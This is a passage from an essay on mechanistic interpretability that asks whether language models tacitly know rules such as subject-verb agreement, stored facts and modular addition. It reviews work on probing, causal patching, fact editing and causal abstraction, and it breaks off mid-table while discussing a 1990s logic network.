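Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect probes that learn the task themselves. They trained probes to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an older language model. They also created a control task in which every word is assigned one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them by memorising words. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

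A simple weighted-sum probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 nodes scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe's success is weak evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any set of labels for individual words. Cutting its extra layer to ten nodes raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed its accuracy on parts of speech.

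*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for judging probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to two more recent models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control.

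*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also casts doubt on the remedy, questioning the assumption that a high score on random labels must come from the probe itself. Its probe scored 74.48% on such labels, but the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective of the probes compared. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, which penalises memorising them.

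A control task would not rule out my imaginary probe for carrying. The control would give each of the 100 pairs of units digits a random label, and a probe that can only add one weight per digit would do badly on most such labellings. The probe would therefore have high selectivity, even though the network had not computed the carry.

### The difference between a state and a rule

A rule is also different from the states it applies to, a distinction that much of the literature on probing overlooks. A probe that detects that "keys" is plural has found one such state in the activations. The rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb lies in how one state leads to another, so it has to be in the weights that turn one set of activations into the next.

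A network could mark every noun as singular or plural and still choose its verbs at random. A probe could then identify each noun's grammatical number perfectly, even though the network had no rule of agreement. BERT's activations at the masked verb are more informative, because the number there must have come from other words. But a network that copied the number of the nearest noun would also have number information at the verb, and in most sentences it would be correct.

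To show that a network has the rule, researchers need evidence about the transition from its state at the subject to its state at the verb. Changing the first state has to cause the right change at the verb, and the same mechanism, Davies's causal common factor, has to connect the two in different sentences.

### Ablation, erasure and patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. The choice of replacement value can affect the result. If a carry component outputs 1 in the 45% of two-digit sums that need a carry and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.45, a value it never takes in normal operation. Errors after replacing its output with this average may come from the unusual value as well as from the missing information. Ablation can also miss a component that matters, because other components sometimes take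 over when it is removed.

Erasure is more selective because it removes only one property from the activations. For example, two nodes might have activations of 3 and 1 for "keys", and −1 and −3 for "key". A probe that adds them gets 4 for the plural and −4 for the singular. To erase grammatical number, we subtract half the total from each activation, which leaves 1 and −1 for both words, so the probe gets 0 for both. The difference between the two activations is still 2, so if that difference carries the word's meaning, the meaning survives.

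In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on two inputs and copies some activations from one run into the other. If we copy the carry signal from 15 + 85 into a run on 15 + 82, a network with a carry mechanism should answer 107 instead of 97. Davies preferred this kind of revision over damage. A network can make errors for many reasons, but 107 would be hard to explain without a carry.

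### Erasing number from BERT

Lasri and colleagues used erasure to test whether BERT relies on the information about grammatical number their probes had found. They removed the direction one probe used, trained another probe on what was left, and removed its direction too, repeating this until no probe of this simple kind could recover the number. The repetition matters because a network may encode a property more than once. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test whether a property is necessary.

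The researchers then tested BERT on the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected. Erasing number at the subject made BERT choose the wrong verb more often, but only in the first eight layers. Erasing it at the verb had the same effect only after the ninth layer. So information about number seems to leave the subject's position in the earlier layers, and by the last three layers the verb's position no longer depends on getting it from elsewhere.

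BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs, so the encoding changes between subject and verb. Erasing the directions found for nouns at the verb did not hurt BERT's performance, nor did erasing those found for verbs at the noun. Probes alone would have been misleading, because one probe trained on nouns and verbs together could read the number of both.

Lasri and colleagues also blocked parts of BERT's attention. Accuracy fell by about 10% at most when the verb's position could not draw directly on the subject, and by up to about 40% when no word could. Much of the information about the subject therefore reaches the verb's position through other words. A causal common factor can be spread out in this way, but these figures are averages over many sentences, so they do not show that BERT uses the same route in each.

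### Circuits for agreement

A circuit is a part of a network that causes its behaviour on one task. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits for agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Because single nodes are hard to interpret, they first trained sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large stock. Many features have a recognisable role, such as responding to plural nouns.

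To find the features that matter, they compared inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measured the model's preference for "are" over "is" as m = log P("are") − log P("is"). For each feature, they estimated how much m would change for "The teacher" if the feature took the value it has for "The teachers", and they kept the features with the largest effects.

They graded each circuit by its faithfulness. If m(C) is the average preference for the correct verb when everything outside circuit C is set to its average value, m(M) the preference of the whole model and m(∅) the preference when everything is averaged, then

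faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. The test for completeness computes the same score for everything outside the circuit, which should be close to 0. Fewer than 100 features and leftover terms accounted for most of the model's preference, whereas about 1,500 ordinary nodes accounted for only half. The leftover terms hold whatever the autoencoders fail to capture, so a circuit that includes them is partly uninterpreted. *RelP* (2025) later repeated this test with another way of estimating effects and obtained more faithful circuits of ordinary nodes.

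The circuit that Marks and colleagues inspected most closely handles sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the clause and carry that information there. This account is easy to follow, but the 86-node circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it left about four-fifths of the preference for the matching verb unexplained.

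Comparing the circuits is more useful for judging whether there is one cause. The circuit for relative clauses overlapped considerably with the one for phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". Both overlapped less with the circuits for sentences where the verb directly follows its subject. Pythia-70M may therefore have something like one mechanism for agreement at a distance and another for neighbouring words. A claim that it knows "the rule of agreement" would treat the two as one.

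*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence so far for a common cause. It describes a circuit in Pythia-1B, a larger model of the same family, that consists of 18 nodes and one attention head (one of several that work in parallel in a layer). Ten of the nodes act at the subject. They respond strongly to plural nouns, but they respond to singular nouns about as much as to words that are not nouns, which suggests that the singular is a default. The head carries the signal to the last word before the verb, where the other eight nodes affect the choice of verb.

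The researchers measured the model's preference on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The log odds in favour of the right verb averaged 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1. When they replaced all the circuit's activations with their averages, the log odds fell to 0.76, or about 2 to 1. They call the proportion lost, (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%, the circuit's necessity. They also replaced the circuit's activations with those from the other sentence in the pair. A complete switch in preference would have taken the log odds from 3.48 to −3.48. They fell to −2.29, which is 83% of the way, and the researchers call this proportion the circuit's sufficiency.

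| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase ("the keys to the cabinet") | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause, subject type ("the guard who helps the pilots") | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause, object type ("the guard who the pilots help") | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only sentences of the type in the first row. If the network used separate mechanisms for different constructions, we would not expect the results in the other rows. The circuit also worked with new subjects and verbs, but it failed when the researchers added an adverb to the end of the test phrases.

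The researchers do not regard this as the complete mechanism, and they identified a second head that carries some of the signal. The percentages are shares of an average preference, so a necessity of 78% could mean that the circuit supplies about four-fifths of the preference in every sentence, or all of it in most sentences and none in the rest. Only a breakdown by sentence could show that the circuit helps in every case, as Davies's definition requires.

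The same work shows that a model's mechanism can change while its behaviour stays much the same, so similar behaviour is not enough to establish a shared mechanism. Pythia-1B chose the right verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and in 94.8% at the end of training. Between those points, the main route for grammatical number moved from two attention heads to a third.

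### Editing a fact

Changing a network's weights can also test for a causal common factor. If the network uses one mechanism to answer every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, altering that mechanism should change all those answers and no others.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried this with two older language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They first located the facts with a method they call causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" much less likely. They then restored one activation at a time to its original value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single layer's activations at the last token of the name recovered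 up to 8.7 points. At that token, the blocks of nodes in the middle layers contributed most.

Meng and colleagues think of such a block as a memory that receives a pattern for the subject, k, and returns a pattern for what the model has learned about it. Multiplying k by a matrix of weights, W, produces the output. To insert a false fact, they first searched for an output v that would make the model give the new answer. They then changed this one matrix in one layer to

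W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk),

where u is a version of k adjusted for how often patterns of each kind occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For another subject with pattern j, the output shifts by (v − Wk) times uᵀj / uᵀk, which is small if j is sufficiently unlike k.

They scored the edits on generalization and specificity. Generalization is the percentage of rephrased prompts for which the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer remains more probable than the new one.

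| Model | Generalization | Specificity | Specificity before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4% | 75.4% | 78.1% |
| GPT-J | 99.1% | 78.9% | 83.0% |

Ordinary further training on the new fact also generalised well in GPT-J, at 96.6%, but its specificity was only 10.3% because the model learned to give the new answer almost everywhere.

Budding uses these results as preliminary evidence that language models have tacit knowledge. She argues that the edited parts behave much as causal common factors should, since one change affects many wordings and mostly leaves answers about other subjects unchanged. She assumes a perfectly systematic network would score 100% on both measures, and treats the shortfall as a reason for caution. This standard is too harsh for specificity, because the unedited models already preferred the wrong answer for about a fifth of the similar subjects. The edits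 lowered specificity by only 2.7 and 4.1 points.

### What a successful edit shows

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a more serious problem, which is that causal tracing barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. They edited 652 facts in GPT-J at nine different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. If an edit works by altering the stored fact, it should work best at the layer where the fact is stored. But edits at layer 6, the usual choice, achieved 99% of the greatest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other layer they tried except the last achieved more than 96%. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

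Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the network gathers in others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that causal tracing helps answer a different question from where to edit, not that it is worthless.

This weakens Budding's argument, as she partly acknowledges, and the formula for the edit suggests why. The new weights return v whenever the pattern for the subject is close to k, and the rephrased prompts all kept the subject's name unchanged. Such an edit would therefore change the answers to many wordings even if the network had previously handled each wording separately. Because the edit installs a common factor, its success is not evidence that there was one before. The high generalization score does support the more modest claim that the network represents a name in much the same way whatever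 the surrounding words.

Edits also fail to spread to the consequences of a fact. Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would conclude that it is in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested prominent editing methods on such related facts and found that the methods often failed to change them consistently. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best, which suggests that part of the problem is the edits rather than the models' ability to draw conclusions. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models do worst on questions that require two steps, and performance generally falls as the number of steps increases. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes combining an edited fact with logical reasoning as the most challenging part of the problem. Even a reversed sentence can require its own edit. Meng and colleagues report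 that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

These failures count against calling the edited item a belief, since a person can combine a belief with other beliefs. They count less against calling it tacit knowledge, which only has to cover the cases that fall under a stated pattern. That pattern can be narrow, such as "prompts that name the Eiffel Tower and ask for its city."

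### How a stored fact differs from a rule

This narrowness matters when drawing conclusions about rules from experiments on facts. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" concerns one subject, and its many cases are different ways of asking about that subject, whereas the rule of agreement covers any subject, including nouns that were not in the network's training data.

Suppose a calculator looks up sums in a table, and directs "15 + 85", "fifteen plus eighty-five" and "add 85 to 15" to the same entry. Changing that entry would change the answer to all three and to no other sum, so by the standards of fact editing it would score 100% for both generalization and specificity. Yet the calculator merely conforms to the rule for carrying, since no single edit of this kind changes the answers to all the sums with a carry.

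Meng and colleagues say they did not investigate numerical or logical knowledge, and their results do not extend to it. Yao and colleagues' patching experiments come closer to testing a rule, because the same small circuit redirects the verb for subjects they did not use to find it.

### Patches that create their own effect

An intervention can also produce the expected change by a route that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction in the activations (one weighted sum of them) and leave the rest unchanged.

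Consider a component with two nodes. The first has an activation of 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but nothing later in the network responds to it. The second could make the verb plural if it became active, but its activation is always 0, so the component has no influence on agreement. Suppose a researcher patches the sum of the two activations from a plural sentence into a singular one, leaving their difference unchanged. The plural sentence has activations of 1 and 0, so the sum becomes 1. The singular sentence has activations of −1 and 0, so the difference stays at −1. The patched activations must therefore be 0 and 1. The second node is now active, and the verb changes to the plural. The researcher appears to have found where the network encodes number, but the patch changed the verb by activating a node that is otherwise always inactive.

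Makelov and colleagues found real examples, including one in a task where a model has to pick the right name to complete a sentence. When they searched for the direction with the greatest effect, they found one in a layer that, according to an earlier analysis, hardly contributes to the task. They also showed that edits of the type Meng and colleagues made are approximately equivalent to patches along one direction. A dormant pathway could therefore explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not seem to hold them. Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method, and for the name task they describe a direction elsewhere in the model that passes further checks.

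In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can satisfy it. They attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. They still credit the original work with advancing the field.

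However common these cases are, the example with two nodes suggests a useful check, which is to patch the whole component as well as the single direction. In the example, patching the whole component would replace −1 and 0 with 1 and 0, and the verb would stay singular. If patching one direction has a large effect and patching the component that contains it has none, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation. Yao and colleagues' attention head passes this check. They found one direction in the head's output using the kind of search that Makelov and colleagues criticise. Patching that direction was 71% sufficient to switch the verb, and patching the entire head was 68% sufficient.

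### Reading propositions off a network

Some researchers hope to go beyond single properties such as "plural" and read whole thoughts from a network. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would keep a running list of a network's goals, judgments and degrees of confidence. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move.

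Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a network is not enough, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. It also matters whether the network treats a proposition as a goal or as a description of the world. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he understands goals and representations broadly enough that even a thermostat can have them.

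Chalmers groups theories of what a state represents by whether they focus on the information the state carries or on how the system uses the state. Probes rely on information, and causal tracing relies almost entirely on use. Chalmers considers the case stronger when a probe finds a state and intervening on that state has the appropriate effects, as in experiments with networks that play board games. But to use probes, researchers must specify each proposition in advance and know when it is true. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that researchers weren't looking for, though they are better at finding concepts than at showing how these combine into propositions. Chalmers thinks developing reliable methods could take decades.

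Even a perfect log of this kind might leave out the rules. Dennett's chess program tended to bring its queen out early, though nothing in the program stated that aim, so a log could list every judgment the program made and still omit the tendency. Chalmers distinguishes judgments active at a given moment, which would be in the activations, from standing beliefs, which would be in the weights. A tacit rule need not be a judgment or a standing belief, because it can consist in the way one judgment leads to another.

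Two of his proposed extensions would help. "Reason logging" would record which earlier states supported each new one, and "mechanism logging" would record which parts of the network were responsible. For 15 + 85, a log with both might link "the units digits add up to ten" to "add one to the tens" and record the component responsible for the link. If the log showed the same component for that link in all 3,645 sums that need a carry, it would be evidence of a rule, even though no entry states the rule.

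## Matching the whole computation to an algorithm

Before concluding that a network contains the rule for a whole task, researchers have to account for every step from input to output, not just a single step such as the carry.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying is a behaviourally faithful explanation of a calculator that looks up sums in a table, because both give the same answers. It would be explanatorily faithful only if the calculator also carried.

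### Borrowing a value from another input

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues proposed an experimental test for such a match. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can pair each of the algorithm's variables with a separate part of the network, so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the paired part. The algorithm can leave out thousands of the network's connections, as long as the effects agree.

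Their example is a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. A person might first compute s = a + b and then add c, and we want to know whether the network uses the same algorithm. For the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes s = 3 and outputs 6. For (4, 5, 6), it computes s = 9. If we run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but set s to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

We then do the same to the network. We copy the activations at the place where we think it holds s from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the network holds a + b there and uses it as the algorithm does, it should answer 12. An answer of 6 would mean the replacement had no effect, and 15 would suggest the place already holds the total of all three digits. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching in which we use an algorithm to predict the exact result.

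With these numbers, the result would show that the place holds the sum of two digits, but not which two. The network would also answer 12 if the place held b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (10 + 2). Borrowing from (4, 6, 9) would be more informative, because the answer would be 13 if the place held a + b, 16 if it held b + c, and 15 if it held a + c. The definition avoids such coincidences by requiring the network and the algorithm to agree for every ordered pair of inputs. There are 1,000 possible three-digit inputs, so there are a million pairs.

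Trained networks rarely agree with an algorithm every time, so researchers usually report a score. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of interchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

accuracy = (interchanges with matching outputs) / (interchanges tried).

If both inputs are always the same, nothing changes, and the score is simply the network's ordinary accuracy at matching the algorithm's answers.

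The score should be compared with a baseline. Two random pairs of digits have the same sum 6.7% of the time, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change in the answer. An otherwise perfect network would therefore score 6.7% even if we made the replacement somewhere that didn't affect its answers. For a variable with two equally common values, such as singular and plural, the baseline would be at least 50%. In their 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues therefore paid particular attention to replacements for which the algorithm predicts a different answer.

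### Partial matches in language

Those experiments tested networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from templates, and some were odd, such as "every silly professor sells not every book". An algorithm supplied the correct answers by working out how each phrase in one sentence relates to the matching phrase in the other, then combining these relations step by step. On a difficult set of new examples, BERT was right 88.5% of the time and an LSTM was right 46.3% of the time.

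To find out whether BERT computed the same relations, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples and tried interchanges between all of them at many places in the network. For each relation, they looked for the largest group of examples within which every interchange gave the answer the algorithm predicted. For almost every relation, they found a place in BERT where this group was substantial. The groups for the LSTM were much smaller. Probes were far less discriminating, and detected the relation between the objects of the two sentences at nearly every place tested, although interchanges worked at only a few.

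This is good evidence that BERT used some of the algorithm's intermediate results, but it doesn't show that BERT's computation matched the whole algorithm. The researchers tested each relation separately, and the groups of examples that passed may have been different. They also selected each group because the test succeeded on it. To predict BERT's response to a new interchange, someone would need to know beforehand whether the new sentences belonged to the group.

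A variable may also be spread over several nodes, as grammatical number was in the example of "key" and "keys". *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method that looks for such combinations of nodes. It treats a layer's activations as a point in space and rotates the axes until one group of coordinates behaves like the variable under interchanges. In the notation of *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), the method replaces the activations h with z = Qh, where Q is a rotation, exchanges some coordinates of z between two runs, and then rotates back.

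The method found perfect matches for two variables, one recording whether two objects are the same and the other whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". But the researchers could split the state matched to entailment into parts that recorded the identity of each word. A state that preserves both words can pass an interchange test for the relation between them, because later layers can still compute the relation. The researchers could not split the state for sameness into records of the two objects, which is better evidence that the network had already compared them.

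### Addition as rotation

An interchange test requires someone to propose an algorithm first. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) instead worked out an algorithm from a trained network, and most people would not have guessed it.

They trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, so the answer is 17. The network had one layer, with four attention heads followed by a block of 512 nodes. Each number was a single token, so the network received no digits and had nothing to carry. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

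The algorithm they found treats the numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock. To add 5 hours to 10 o'clock, we turn the hand 5 places and arrive at 3. The hand passes 12 on the way, so nobody has to subtract 12 afterwards. The network does something similar with 113 places. A position on a circle has two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and the embedding of each number a includes

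cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113.

The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, each step from one number to the next turns the hand by 1/113 of a circle. With k = 14, each step turns the hand 14 times as far, so the hand goes round the circle exactly 14 times in 113 steps.

The attention heads and the block of nodes then combine the two positions, using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

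sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score. For one frequency, the score is proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. This happens when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score.

A smaller case is easy to check by hand. Take addition modulo 7 with k = 1, so that w is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. For a = 3 and b = 5, the coordinates are

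- cos(3w) ≈ −0.901 and sin(3w) ≈ 0.434
- cos(5w) ≈ −0.223 and sin(5w) ≈ −0.975.

The identities give cos(8w) ≈ 0.62 and sin(8w) ≈ 0.78, which is the position of the number 1. The scores for the seven possible answers are:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The correct answer, 1, scores well above its neighbours. With 113 places on the circle, the margin shrinks to 1 − cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.0015. The network turns differences between scores into probabilities, so it would have to multiply these scores by about 1,500 to make the right answer ten times as likely as the next-best answer. That would require very large weights, which the training method penalised.

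Changing the frequency does not help, because 113 is prime and every frequency produces the same set of scores in a different order. But the runners-up depend on the frequency. With k = 14, they are the answers 8 places away from the right one, because 14 × 8 = 112, just short of the 113 that makes a full turn. With k = 35, those same answers score −0.99. The network adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than about 2.6.

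### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found the first clue in the weights. They broke the embeddings down into waves of different frequencies, and only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any significant degree. Later parts of the network made substantial use of only five. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, were enough to reproduce the weights that turn the 512 nodes' activations into scores, with an error below 0.55% of the weights' overall size.

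Each pattern uses one weighted sum of the nodes' activations. If the network works as proposed, these ten sums should be proportional to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) for the five frequencies. These formulas accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variation in each sum across all pairs of numbers. For 433 of the 512 nodes, a formula with products of sines and cosines at a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the node's activation.

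The products need explaining, because a node ordinarily multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. Attention can multiply how much it draws on a token by the information it takes from that token, and both quantities depend on the input. In two of the four heads, both were mostly waves of the same frequency, so multiplying them gives the kind of terms the identities require. The other two heads seem mainly to amplify the embeddings.

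To check that the network relied on this structure, the researchers changed it and measured the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. A lower loss is better.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of 433 nodes with the formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten sums | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten sums and keep everything else | 5.27 |

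Without the ten sums, the network does worse than if it gave all 113 answers the same probability, which would result in a loss of ln 113 ≈ 4.73. Keeping only the ten sums makes it slightly better. The researchers also removed frequencies from the final scores, and found that removing any one of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the others did no harm.

Together, these findings make a much stronger case than a successful probe or a single patch, because they cover the route from the embeddings to the answer. The account is least complete for the block of nodes. The researchers fitted formulas to what the nodes do but did not fully derive this behaviour from the weights, and 79 nodes did not fit well. An interchange test could add evidence. If we copied only the two sums for frequency 14 from another pair of numbers, the account would predict a new score for each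 of the 113 answers. Four waves would still peak at the original answer, and one would peak at the other pair's answer.

### How the structure forms during training

After about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised its training examples but still did badly on new ones. At around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on new examples rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

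The algorithm let Nanda and colleagues follow what happened in between. They measured how well the network did on all pairs when they kept only the five frequencies in its scores, and how well it did on the training pairs when they removed those frequencies. The measurements suggest three phases:

- **Memorisation, up to about 1,400 passes.** The network learned the training examples without using the five frequencies.
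- **Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400 passes.** Accuracy on new pairs stayed low. But removing the five frequencies did more and more damage on the training pairs, and keeping only those frequencies gave better and better results.
- **Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000 passes.** The network lost most of what it had memorised, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped.

Weight decay, which continually shrinks the network's weights during training, probably drove this change. Storing thousands of separate answers requires larger weights than the circular algorithm does, so shrinking the weights favours the algorithm once it works. Without weight decay or a similar measure, the network never generalised.

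A behavioural test after 9,000 passes would have suggested that the network had only memorised its examples, although most of the mechanism was already in place. (The attention components that Ahuja and colleagues switched off hid a better rule in much the same way.) At that stage, the network's answers to familiar sums came partly from memory and partly from the algorithm, so neither "it knows the rule" nor "it has memorised the answers" would have described it well. The researchers could see this only in retrospect, because they needed the finished network to find out which five frequencies to track.

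Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks. The match was looser in some other variants. One network trained on 80% of the pairs used only two frequencies, and the proposed cosines explained 63.9% of the variation in its scores, compared with 95% for the main network. It still answered more than 99.95% of new sums correctly.

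Later work has found similar waves in different kinds of networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports them in networks that read one input at a time, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) investigates how they emerge in two-layer networks without attention. But networks with similar waves do not necessarily use the same algorithm, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition.

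### What the network knows

We could say that Nanda and colleagues' network knows how to add and take the remainder, or that it knows a trigonometric procedure. Both descriptions can be right, because they describe the network at different levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. The computational level describes what a system computes and why. This network computes addition modulo 113. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps a system uses. This one represents numbers as positions on circles and combines them using trigonometric identities. The implementation level describes how a physical system carries out those steps, here a computer chip multiplying matrices.

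Tacit knowledge does not fit neatly into either of the top two levels. The computational level does not distinguish a system that knows the rule from a table of all 12,769 answers, because both compute the same function. The algorithmic level includes details that seem irrelevant to whether a system knows a rule. In *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, Peacocke (1986) proposed a level between them, level 1.5. A description at this level states which information a system draws on, but not how it uses that information.

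In Evans's language of 100 sentences, a speaker who has memorised every sentence and one who knows the 20 words are alike at the computational level, but they differ at level 1.5 because only the second draws on information about words. Two speakers who both draw on the words might differ at the algorithmic level, if one looks up the name first and the other the predicate.

At level 1.5, a table for addition modulo 113 draws on 12,769 separate facts, while Nanda and colleagues' network draws on each number's position in a cycle of 113 and one way of combining positions. Networks that use other frequencies draw on the same information, encoded differently. The network also meets Davies's requirement of a causal common factor, since each of its five frequencies contributes to the scores in every sum. So there is a good case that the network tacitly knows the rule for adding around a cycle of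 113.

The network finds the remainder without first working out the full sum. A person who added first would work out 60 + 70 = 130 and then subtract 113. In the circular algorithm, the hand for 60 + 70 ends up in the same place as the hand for 5 + 12, because both sums have the remainder 17. Nothing in the ten sums distinguishes 130 from 17, and no later step subtracts 113. "It knows how to add and take the remainder" therefore correctly describes the function the network computes, but not the steps it takes.

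Interchange accuracy would not reveal this difference. If we take the two-step algorithm's intermediate sum from 60 + 70, the algorithm outputs 17. If we take the network's ten sums from the same input, the network also outputs 17, and the two would agree for every other input as well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for all variables means every intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. But the score compares only the final answers. The full definition of causal abstraction is stricter, because each state of the network can correspond to only one value of the variable. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the match fails if two inputs produce the same state but require different values, as inputs that sum to 130 and 17 would here.

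The trigonometric identities explain why the procedure gives the right answers, and an engineer designing such a network would need to know them. But the network only has to carry out the multiplications and additions they describe. The evidence doesn't suggest that it represents the identities or could use them for anything else. It supports ascribing to the network tacit knowledge of a procedure, but not knowledge of trigonometry.

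### A rule of inference in a small network

Researchers were already looking for rules inside trained networks in the 1990s. In *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, the philosopher Istvan Berkeley describes a network he and his colleagues analysed in 1995. It had ten nodes between its input and output and learned to classify 576 short arguments by type and to judge whether they were valid. One type was modus ponens, which has the form "if A then B; A; therefore B".

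The researchers recorded how active each of the ten nodes was for every argument. The activations often fell into separate bands, and the researchers looked for what the arguments in each band had in common. One node simply detected logical words. Its average activation was 0.03 for arguments with "or", 0.11 for those with "if … then" and 0.82 for those with "not both … and". Other nodes were harder to label because their bands depended on several properties at once.

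Every valid modus ponens argument produced the same combination of bands across the ten nodes. Berkeley compared the properties behind this combination with the textbook rule:

| Condition | Textbook rule | Network |
|---|---|---|
| The main connective is "if … then" | Yes | Yes |
| The second premise has the same letter as the "if" part | Yes | Yes |
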